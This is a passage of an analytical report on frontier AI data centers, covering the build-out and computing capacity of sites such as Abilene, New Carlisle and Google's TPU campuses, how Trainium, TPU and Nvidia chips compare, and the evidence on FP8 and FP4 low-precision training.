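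Abilene probably passed a gigawatt around 1 November 2026, three to four months later than Epoch AI had forecast. The first six buildings have 882 MW of facility power, and the seventh takes the site over the threshold. Crusoe's own schedule was later than Epoch AI's forecast. In March 2026 it expected to reach 1.2 GW by the end of the year, and it appears to have kept to that.

The delay at Prometheus is much longer. The site's 676 MW of IT power corresponds to 811 MW of facility power with the hyperscaler factor of 1.2, or 946 MW with 1.4. On Epoch AI's current dates, it would pass a gigawatt in July 2027 with the factor of 1.2 and in January 2027 with 1.4, so it would be eight to fourteen months late. It would also miss the target set by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Economy Middle East reported that he had promised a 1 GW cluster in 2026, though he did not specify a measure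 of power.

Fairwater Atlanta will not reach a gigawatt unless Microsoft takes more buildings. The same two factors give it 760 to 890 MW. Here the forecast was wrong mainly about size, though the last two buildings also opened three months after the date Epoch AI had given for the site.

Some of these differences, particularly at Prometheus, come from corrections to Epoch AI's estimates rather than slow construction. But there were also delays at Abilene and Prometheus, where buildings looked finished from above months before the computers in them were running, so forecasts that rely on satellite images will tend to be too early. If computing capacity grows fourfold a year, a four-month delay corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in capacity.

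### Which models the companies trained there

The clearest statement is about Abilene. At an event on 11 March 2026, Altman said that OpenAI was training a model there that he hoped would become "the best model in the world". He did not name it, but it was probably GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. According to a press report in late March, an OpenAI model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later confirmed that Spud was GPT-5.5. Altman did not say whether the chips at Abilene were used for pretraining, RL or both.

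Only Buildings 1 and 2 were running at the time, so GPT-5.5 had at most about 100,000 B200 chips at Abilene, a quarter of the site's present capacity. It probably had fewer, because the two buildings were handling inference as well as training, as Tom's Hardware reported that month. No one has yet publicly named a model trained on the whole site.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is less direct. In January 2026, after a $20 billion funding round, xAI announced that it had begun training Grok 5. DonanımHaber's *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı* reports this alongside the opening of Colossus 2 and says that xAI trains Grok at both Colossus sites, but it doesn't say where Grok 5 is being trained. Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in May, so any training of Grok 5 in Memphis after that must have been at Colossus 2. In the January announcement, xAI also claimed to have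 more than a million H100-equivalents at the two sites, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of 550,000 for the end of 2025.

Musk has since said that the chips powered by the new grid connection will train more advanced versions of Grok, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电*, a Chinese report from early December. This is a plan, and SpaceX's leases compete with it for the same chips.

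Meta has been the only user of Prometheus since the site opened and has had over 400,000 H100e there since January 2026, so it could have trained its Muse models at the site. However, Epoch AI's record of Prometheus does not link it to Muse or any other model, and Meta does not appear to have said where it trained Muse. Microsoft describes the Fairwater sites as built for training, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI seems to have named a model trained at the Atlanta site.

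### The next Nvidia sites

Three much larger sites are due in 2028. The first phase of Hyperion, Meta's campus in rural Louisiana, should open in January 2028 with 1,632 MW of IT power and 4.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026). The 1,632 MW is a projection, although Heffernan lists it as already in operation. In April 2026 two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling, but no building had working computers. ITPro had reported in 2025 that a first phase of 1.5 GW would open in 2026. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually have a capacity of 5 GW, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that much capacity at this location alone.

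The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened in April 2026 with 369 MW, and a second should double that in February 2027. A plan for nine more buildings replaced an earlier design in spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates that they will be ready in May 2028 and that the finished site will have 2,263 MW and 4.5 million H100e, the most power of any site Epoch tracks. In November 2025, Epoch had expected the site to be complete by September 2027. The new date is rough because it assumes an average construction time of two years from when builders began levelling the ground.

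Stargate New Mexico, near the Mexican border at Santa Teresa, is at an earlier stage of construction. Oracle will again own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 1,750 MW and 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028. Satellite images from June 2026 showed earthworks and partly built main buildings without finished roofs. The campus will generate its own electricity from up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn gas into power without burning it, and Cleanview has found no public plan to connect it to the grid. Epoch AI also projects that OpenAI will get a site of about 2 GW and 4.2 million H100e in Shackelford County, close to Abilene, in the same quarter.

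Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and Stargate New Mexico are projected to have 2.0 to 2.7 times Abilene's IT power but four to five times its computing capacity, because they are assumed to use newer chips. Abilene has about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. The Microsoft expansion next door, with Rubin chips, would have about 2,200, and New Mexico about 2,900. If Nvidia's chips were delayed, the sites would have less computing capacity than projected, even if the buildings opened on time.

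By Epoch AI's dates, Colossus 2 should reach 1.8 million H100e in February 2027, and none of the other sites covered here would overtake it until Hyperion opens eleven months later. An Iowa site called QTS Cedar Rapids could overtake it sooner. Epoch AI lists Meta as that site's user, but only speculatively, and in October cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100e. SpaceX could also exceed 1.8 million H100e during those eleven months if it comes close to its own targets.

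## The Trainium and TPU sites used by Anthropic and Google

Amazon built Project Rainier's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic and filled it with Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs developed. Anthropic also rents TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designs with the chip company Broadcom and uses for most of its own model development.

### How the chips differ from Blackwell

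The first six rows of the table give the specifications that Amazon, Google and Nvidia publish, with speeds measured without sparsity. The last two rows are estimates. The estimates for Trainium2 and the Nvidia chips are based on power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). For Trainium3 and TPU v7, the power figures are calculated from Epoch AI's entries for New Carlisle and for Lake Mariner, a TPU site in New York.

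| Per chip | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | 667 | 671 | 2,307 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Peak FP8 speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | 1,299 | 2,517 | 4,614 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Peak FP4 speed (10^12 FLOP/s) | none listed | 2,517 | none listed | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 186 GB | up to 288 GB |
| Memory speed (TB per second) | 2.9 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8 | 8 |
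| Chips in one fast-linked group | 64 | up to 144 | 9,216 | 72 | 72 |
| IT power | 870 W | 1,220 W | 1,670 W | 2,090 W | 2,220 W |
| H100e per megawatt | 754 | 1,040 | 1,400 | 1,210 | 1,140 |

A Trainium2 has about a quarter of a Blackwell's speed in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a site needs almost four times as many chips for the same computing capacity. Trainium3 nearly doubles the 8-bit speed but leaves the 16-bit speed almost unchanged. Each chip also needs more power, so Trainium3 does about 28% less 16-bit arithmetic per megawatt than Trainium2. The H100e figure therefore overstates what Trainium3 adds for a company that trains in BF16. TPU v7 (Ironwood) comes within 8% of Blackwell's speed in both formats and appears to use less power per unit of compute, though that depends on Epoch AI's estimate of its power demand.

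Trainium2 compares better on memory: for every unit of 8-bit speed, it can read about 40% more data per second than a B200. This matters for generating text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token and may spend more time waiting for data than calculating. RL requires generating a lot of text. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (2025), a report by SemiAnalysis, argues that Anthropic's RL depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and that Trainium2 is competitive with Nvidia's chips on cost per unit of memory speed. The cost comparison uses the firm's own assumptions, and the report offers no measurements of Anthropic's workloads to support the claim about RL.

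A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. The size of the fast-linked group matters because links within a group are much faster than the network between groups. Amazon's group for Trainium2, the UltraServer, has four servers with 16 chips each, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and adds up to only 42 H100e. Trainium3 comes in groups of 64 or 144 chips. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, compare Amazon's approach to an "Amazon Basics" version of Nvidia's racks. The 144-chip group has 183 H100e, almost the same as a 72-chip Nvidia rack.

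Google connects its TPUs in much larger groups, called pods. A full TPU v7 pod has about 21,500 H100e, equivalent to more than a hundred Nvidia racks. This comparison somewhat overstates the pod's advantage, because each TPU connects directly only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and data for a distant chip has to pass through others. Nvidia's switches connect any two chips in a rack directly. But a pod still gives engineers far more freedom in how they divide a model before they have to use the slower network.

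### New Carlisle from 2024 to 2028

Land clearing at New Carlisle began in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were probably operating by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates their capacity at 398 MW and 300,000 H100e, which made the campus the largest AI data center by computing capacity at the time. The June date is inferred from the roofs, which had been complete for more than five months. In October, Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services, provided firmer evidence when he said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's figure for the seven buildings is equivalent to about 457,000 of these chips.

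Reports differ on when Anthropic went from half a million Trainium2 chips to a million. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS's Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* reports that Anthropic planned to exceed a million by the end of 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported on 29 October that Claude was already running on a million. He also reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Project Rainier spans Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, so the million includes chips outside the New Carlisle, Indiana site.

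Epoch AI's estimates fit the later date better. New Carlisle had about 720,000 Trainium2 chips by late December, after four more buildings opened there, and an Amazon site in Mississippi had about 325,000. The total is just over a million, not counting Pennsylvania. New Carlisle alone passed a million in March 2026, when Buildings 12 to 16 brought it to 910 MW and the equivalent of 686,000 H100s.

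That step also made New Carlisle a gigawatt site by facility power, if Amazon's overhead is close to the 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. Epoch AI had forecast in November 2025 that the site would reach a gigawatt in January, so it was about two months late. It kept closer to schedule than the other four sites in that forecast.

The latest addition, Buildings 17 and 18, brought the campus to 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e on 19 October 2026. These buildings appear to contain Trainium3, although Epoch AI's summary of the site still mentions only Trainium2. Epoch AI's figures for the two buildings, 132,000 H100e and 127 MW, work out at 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with 754 for the first sixteen buildings. The ratio is also 1,040 for the buildings planned for 2028, which Epoch AI does list as Trainium3. If Buildings 17 and 18 use Trainium3 too, they hold about 104,000 of those chips.

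Amazon's plans are consistent with this. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Garman, in the interview where he gave the 500,000 figure, said AWS was preparing to deploy Trainium3 at Rainier sites. However, nobody outside the companies seems to have confirmed which chips went into these two buildings or that the buildings opened in October. In June, satellite images showed finished roofs but incomplete generators and cooling equipment. Epoch AI reached the October date by adding a typical construction time and four extra months.

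New Carlisle now has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity. Most of its chips are Trainium2s, which do about as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's older H100s, whereas Abilene has only Blackwells. At Abilene's compute per watt, New Carlisle would have about 1.28 million H100e. Abilene probably does have more compute, but Epoch AI's usual margin for a former record-holder is a factor of 1.3, so New Carlisle could have as much as 1.06 million H100e, more than the estimate for Abilene.

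The ranking also depends on whether arithmetic speed or memory speed matters more. New Carlisle has about 76% of Abilene's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its total memory bandwidth is slightly higher. Its 1.15 million chips can together read about 3.5 million TB per second, compared with 3.2 million for Abilene's 403,000 chips. If SemiAnalysis is right about Anthropic's RL, New Carlisle is better suited to that stage of training than its H100e figure suggests.

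Fourteen more buildings should bring New Carlisle to 1,925 MW and 1.75 million H100e in March 2028. The power figure comes from an air-quality permit filed in May 2026. It is compatible with the 2.2 GW that *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (DataCenterNews, 2025) gives for the finished campus, if the 2.2 GW includes cooling. The date is less certain, because Epoch AI counted 22 months from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but its entry for 3 June describes the land as bare. If the June entry is correct, the buildings may open later.

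### Anthropic's other Trainium and TPU capacity

Anthropic probably uses three other sites of this kind. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for them and New Carlisle, with the date from which each figure applies.

| Site | Chips | Anthropic's use | IT power and H100e now | Projected IT power and H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Trainium2, probably some Trainium3 | confirmed | 1,037 MW; 818,000 (October 2026) | 1,925 MW; 1,746,000 (March 2028) |
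| Madison, Mississippi | Trainium2 | speculative | 284 MW; 214,000 (June 2025) | 683 MW; 514,000 (March 2028) |
| Ridgeland, Mississippi | Trainium2 | speculative | 228 MW; 171,000 (May 2026) | 840 MW; 788,000 (September 2028) |
| Lake Mariner, New York | TPU v7 | likely | 210 MW; 293,000 (October 2026) | 378 MW; 527,000 (March 2027) |

If Anthropic has all four sites to itself, it has about 1.5 million H100e across them, roughly as much as Colossus 2, but split among four locations and at least two kinds of chip. This total excludes the Nvidia chips it leases from SpaceX and others.

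Progress in Mississippi has been slow. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still expected Madison to reach 514,000 H100e that September. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* now projects March 2028, because only two of the seven additional buildings had finished roofs in June. It assumes that all seven will contain Trainium2, which would be two generations behind if Amazon's Trainium4 arrives before 2028. With Trainium3, the added power would support about 415,000 H100e instead of 300,000. For the later buildings at the neighbouring site, Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* projects a ratio of compute to power that matches Trainium3. It expects those buildings in 2028, assuming that construction began by July 2026 and takes as long as it did for the first four.

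Lake Mariner is on a former coal plant site on the shore of Lake Ontario. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* dates the start of its first TPU building to May 2026, after a drone video showed cooling units in operation. The second building accounts for four fifths of the site's present 293,000 H100e, but the evidence for it is thinner. The developer, TeraWulf, had promised power by the third quarter, and Epoch AI allowed until the end of October. Because of its choice of chip, Lake Mariner has 70% more computing capacity than Ridgeland with slightly less power.

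The chips at Lake Mariner belong to the AI XPV Platform, a financing company that Broadcom set up with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. According to Converge Digest, it borrows against the chips, so their cost does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that a first $35 billion in financing closed in June 2026 to deploy 1 GW. Lake Mariner, when finished, would account for over a third of that capacity. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI together by the end of 2028, far more than the sites identified so far would provide.

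Two contracts signed in April 2026 should add much more capacity. In an agreement quoted in Wccftech's *Amazon Doubles Down On Anthropic With $5 Billion Fresh Injection*, Amazon promised up to 5 GW, including almost 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of the year. Among the known sites, New Carlisle grew by 411 MW between January and November and Ridgeland opened with 228 MW, which would supply about two thirds of that first gigawatt. The rest must be elsewhere or still to come.

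The other contract gives Anthropic about 3.5 GW of TPUs from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. If the 3.5 GW refers to IT power, it would provide almost 5 million H100e at the TPU v7's compute per watt, and more with later chips. Neither contract specifies how much of the capacity will be in one place, which matters as much as the total for a single training run.

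At the end of 2025, Trainium2 supplied about half of Anthropic's computing power, measured in megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the share between 35% and 70% and the company's total at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. The total rests largely on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three quarters as much as OpenAI. That estimate warrants some suspicion because OpenAI is a competitor and because Anthropic reportedly paid only 42% as much as OpenAI for cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and capacity that arrived late in the year could each explain part of the gap.

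### Google's many campuses

Google owned more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100e, but had no site among the five largest. In Epoch AI's data from mid-2026, thirteen Google campuses together had about 1.7 million H100e, and only three had more than 200,000. Red Oak, south of Dallas, is typical. Epoch AI's *Google Red Oak* estimates that the site has 77 MW of IT power and 108,000 H100e in older TPU v6e chips, and that its power will double by the end of 2026.

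The largest exception is Pryor, in Oklahoma, which Epoch AI has since put at 637,000 H100e, not far below Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta. Several of the others are close together. Data Center Richness treats the campuses around Omaha, including Council Bluffs across the river in Iowa, as one cluster, and does the same for those around Columbus. In the mid-2026 data, Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs together had about 380,000 H100e, and the two Columbus campuses had 430,000. Whether such a group can serve as one machine depends on the network between the campuses. Google has trained models across several data centers before.

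Much of this hardware is not available for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic and companies that pay to use Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, had about 1.6 million H100e for research, training and inference at the end of that year. The estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.6 million because DeepMind's share of Google's total is largely a guess.

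Google's first gigawatt-scale site would be Goodnight, near Claude, Texas. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* projects 1,006 MW and 2.0 million H100e by October 2027, which would make it larger than Colossus 2's projected size three months before Hyperion opens. The developer is Crusoe, as at Abilene, and the buildings at the two sites are similar. Google confirmed its partnership with Crusoe to Cleanview, which also found a permit application for a 933 MW gas plant on the site. The first building should open in December 2026, six months later than Epoch AI was predicting in the middle of the year.

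Epoch AI lists Nvidia B300 and Rubin chips at Goodnight, but no TPUs. By its figures, Rubin chips would supply nearly 90% of the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI names Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively, and Google also buys Nvidia chips to rent to cloud customers. Goodnight could therefore be Google's largest site without being where it trains Gemini.

Google's supply of its own chips is growing even faster than its buildings. Somala and You estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65% more than in the second quarter, and the chips were more powerful on average, so their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. This equals the capacity of two sites the size of Abilene, and would need about 1.4 GW of IT power if all the chips used as much power per H100e as the TPU v7.

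Broadcom's accounts support the direction of this estimate, though they do not separate TPUs from its other AI chips. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in the third quarter, more than three times the figure a year earlier. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said that deliveries of TPU v7 for Anthropic were also increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Chips typically start work between six weeks and six months after they ship, so much of this capacity would become available only in late 2026 or early 2027.

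### Which models the companies trained on these chips

Google has published the most specific information about training hardware. According to its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, it trained those models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, spread across more than one data center. Its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists TPUs as the training hardware but does not give their generation or number. There appears to be no comparable disclosure for a model trained on TPU v7.

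Anthropic and Amazon have been less precise. Digital Watch reports that when Project Rainier opened in October 2025, Anthropic said it was already training and serving Claude there, and that the cluster offered more than five times the compute it had used for earlier Claude models. The statement compares amounts of hardware, without naming a model or giving a figure for a training run. Albergotti adds that most of the million chips were running inference, so even at the opening the number available for training was much smaller than a million.

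In 2024, SemiAnalysis had written that Trainium2 was not a proven training chip and that most of the chips would go to inference. The prediction about inference held up, at least at first, but the statement shows that Anthropic also trains on Trainium. New Carlisle therefore belongs in any estimate of what the largest sites could contribute to a training run. It remains unclear whether Anthropic has used the campus for pretraining a leading model, for RL, or mainly for smaller experiments.

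### What the choice of chips costs

SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPU v7 costs Google 44% less per hour over its lifetime than Nvidia's GB200, at similar speed. Anthropic saves less because it rents TPUs from Google and has to pay Google's profit margin as well.

The main drawback is the extra software work. Most AI researchers write programs that could in principle run on any chip, but their speed depends on short, low-level routines that keep a particular chip's arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's routines have had nearly two decades of development and many outside contributors. Trainium and TPUs each have their own compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, and their own way of writing these routines. A company that uses all three kinds of chip has to tune its models for each one or accept lower utilisation on some of its hardware.

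Moving a trained model from one chip to another is easier, because its parameters are only numbers, but the results may differ slightly. Anthropic, which serves Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips, encountered this in 2025. That September, it published an account of three faults that had made Claude's answers worse. One occurred only on TPUs, where a compiler bug sometimes caused the system to discard the most likely next token. Small discrepancies can also disrupt RL if one kind of chip is used to generate the attempts and another to train on them, since the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same attempt.

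For these reasons, developers normally keep the core of a training run on one kind of chip, which makes a mixed fleet less useful for a single run than a uniform fleet of the same size. Anthropic may have well over 2 million H100e by now, including what it rents from SpaceX, but its largest known block of similar chips is the 686,000 H100e of Trainium2 at New Carlisle.

In return, Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI does on Nvidia. A late Trainium generation would hold back New Carlisle and the Mississippi sites but not Lake Mariner. Each site still depends entirely on the suppliers of its own chip. Only Amazon provides Trainium, and TPUs come from Google, which competes with Anthropic, and from Broadcom, which also makes chips for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic has more influence over Amazon than an ordinary customer would. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* describes Anthropic as heavily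 involved in Trainium's design, and Anthropic is by far the chip's largest outside user. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, and New Carlisle accounted for about half of them at the end of 2025.

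## How FP8 and FP4 arithmetic changes the count

The H100-equivalent measures a chip by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. GPT-4, the starting point of the 4x line, was trained in 16-bit arithmetic because its A100 chips have no circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia now pretrains some of its own large models mostly in 4-bit. Although shorter formats are less precise, a chip does more operations per second in them, so some of the growth in training FLOP can come from shorter numbers instead of more hardware or longer runs.

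### How the formats store a number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent sets a power of two, and the fraction sets a point between that power and the next. In FP4, 6 is +1.5 × 2^2. More exponent bits widen a format's range of sizes, and more fraction bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers smaller.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Largest rounding error |
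|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4×10^38 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The rounding errors apply to numbers in the normal range, but very small numbers can round to zero. An FP4 number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Shorter numbers make a chip faster for two reasons. To multiply two floating-point numbers, the chip adds their exponents and multiplies their fractions. The circuit that multiplies fractions grows roughly with the square of their length, so many more short multipliers fit on the same silicon. The chip can also fetch twice as many numbers per second from memory if each is half as long. In practice, halving the length of the numbers usually makes the chip about twice as fast.

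The next table gives Nvidia's published peak speeds without sparsity, in units of 10^12 FLOP/s. Rubin's are preliminary.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | not supported |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, because Nvidia gave it extra FP4 capacity and reduced its capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. Rubin departs further from the usual pattern and is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. One Rubin chip is therefore equivalent to 8.8 H100s for a developer that trains in FP8, but only 4.0 for one that trains in BF16. For a developer using BF16, a site full of Rubin chips has less than half the capacity indicated by its H100e figure.

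### How low-precision training works

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication in the model's linear layers. Each layer needs three matrix products, one to compute its output and two to compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs and parameters. In low-precision training, the chip rounds the numbers going into these products to FP8 or FP4, multiplies them, and adds up the results in a higher-precision format.

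The software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every parameter. A training step usually changes a parameter by a tiny fraction of its value, but neighbouring FP8 numbers are 6% to 12% apart, so rounding would erase most changes made directly to an FP8 copy. The software applies the changes to the master copy and makes a new low-precision copy from it for the next step.

To fit the numbers into the narrow range of a short format, the software groups them into small blocks and gives each block its own scaling factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. Dividing the whole block by 0.002 turns that number into 6, the largest that FP4 can hold. Another number in the block, 0.0072, becomes 3.6, which rounds to 4 and converts back to 0.008, an error of 11%. A third, 0.0003, becomes 0.15 and rounds to zero. Smaller blocks reduce how often one large number causes others in its block to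 round to zero.

Blackwell chips support two FP4 formats, which differ mainly in their scaling. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers a scaling factor that must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, uses blocks of 16 with an FP8 scaling factor for each, plus a 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. The block factors bring NVFP4's storage to 4.5 bits per number.

Scaling is not enough to make FP4 training work. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes several additional measures:

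- The software rounds gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change, up or down at random. A 3.6 becomes 4 with a probability of 60% and 3 with a probability of 40%, so the errors cancel out on average instead of pushing the model in one direction.
- Before one of the backward products, the software mixes the numbers within each block so that an unusually large one is spread over its neighbours.
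- Parameters share scaling factors in square blocks of 16 by 16, so that they round to the same values in the forward and backward passes.
- About 15% of the linear layers, most of them at the end of the model, stay in BF16. So do the attention calculations, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, and the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back.

The loss got worse when Nvidia's researchers removed any one of the first three measures partway through training. When they put every linear layer into FP4, training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling.

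### The evidence for FP8

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used FP8 to train DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. The company says in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that this was the first large open model trained in FP8. DeepSeek first trained two smaller models, of 16 and 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the difference in loss as less than 0.25%.

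This took considerable engineering. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists the parts that stayed in longer formats, including attention and the component that decides which of the model's parameters each token uses. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, add up FP8 products with only about 14 bits of precision, so DeepSeek's software moved the partial sums into 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

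*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of training stability, argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own low-level code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money. The study also warns that a new method may suit only the models and settings on which its developers tuned it. That concern is somewhat weaker now, since Nvidia describes FP8 training as widely adopted by 2025 and used it as the baseline for its own FP4 work. But DeepSeek never trained V3 in BF16, so the 0.25% figure comes from models at most a third its size.

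### The evidence for FP4

In 2025, Nvidia trained two versions of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. The two scored almost the same on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with 62.58% for FP4 and 62.62% for FP8. FP4 did slightly better in mathematics and worse in programming, where it averaged 56.7% against 59.5% for FP8. Nvidia suspects that noise in the tests explains the programming gap, but one pair of runs is not enough to tell.

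Nvidia has since used FP4 for much larger models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them used for any one token, trained on 25 trillion tokens. The researchers found that many gradients were so small that they rounded to zero in FP4, which affected 7% of the parameters by the end of training. When they continued training a copy of the model in an 8-bit format for 1.6 trillion tokens, its loss improved but its test scores did not, so they kept FP4 for the whole run.

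*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what Nvidia says is the largest FP4 training run on record. The model has 550 billion parameters, uses 55 billion of them per token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia had no BF16 version to compare it with, so it made copies after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. On average, the copies' loss was lower than the FP4 model's by less than 0.4%.

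This comparison could miss part of the damage from FP4, because the BF16 copies started from parameters produced by trillions of tokens of FP4 training, and a brief continuation might not recover everything that a full BF16 run would have learned. The third copy's gap shrank to 0.03% only because both versions had started to diverge at that point. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so FP4 rounding at that stage probably did not sustain it, though earlier FP4 training could have contributed.

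A direct comparison at smaller scale gives larger gaps. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens in BF16 and in several versions of NVFP4. With the best version, the final loss was just under 1.2% higher than in BF16 for the smaller model and 0.81% higher for the larger. The smaller model still diverged after 300 billion tokens if all its layers were in FP4. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and the weaker ones often looked better at first, so short tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong method.

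FP4 pretraining works at a scale of several 10^24 FLOP. The published evidence comes almost entirely from Nvidia, which sells the chips that benefit from it, although researchers at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria took part in the latest comparison. No published FP4 run comes close to Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek has been more cautious than Nvidia. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it introduced FP4 only after pretraining, to make the finished model cheaper to run. Its software converted the FP4 parameters back to FP8 for the training arithmetic, so using FP4 did not make training faster.

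### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict a model's loss from its size and data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits to such a formula after training 465 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They treat a model trained in a short format as if it had fewer parameters:

N_eff ≈ N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

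N is the actual number of parameters, P the number of bits, and γ a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The term is cubed because rounding affects the parameters, the intermediate results and the attention calculations separately. As P grows, N_eff approaches N, so going from 16 bits to 8 reduces N_eff only slightly, while each bit removed after that reduces it by more.

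Using fewer bits also reduces the compute needed for each operation, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to find the best compromise. In this formula, the best precision is 7 to 8 bits regardless of the budget. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the lost precision.

These numbers probably underrate FP4. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats, which suit neural networks less well than floating-point ones. They also kept the same design throughout, whereas Nvidia developed its methods specifically to reduce rounding errors. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the shape of the curve than on its constants.

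*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula fitted poorly at low precision. It proposed a new one, which predicts that training in any low-precision format makes the model worse after a certain amount of data. Larger models, higher-precision formats and smaller blocks all raise that limit. Nemotron 3 Super trained on about 2,000 tokens per active parameter, and Nvidia reported that training was stable to the end. The limit therefore seems to be higher than that for its setup, which uses blocks of 16 and keeps some layers in BF16.

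### Three ways to count the same run

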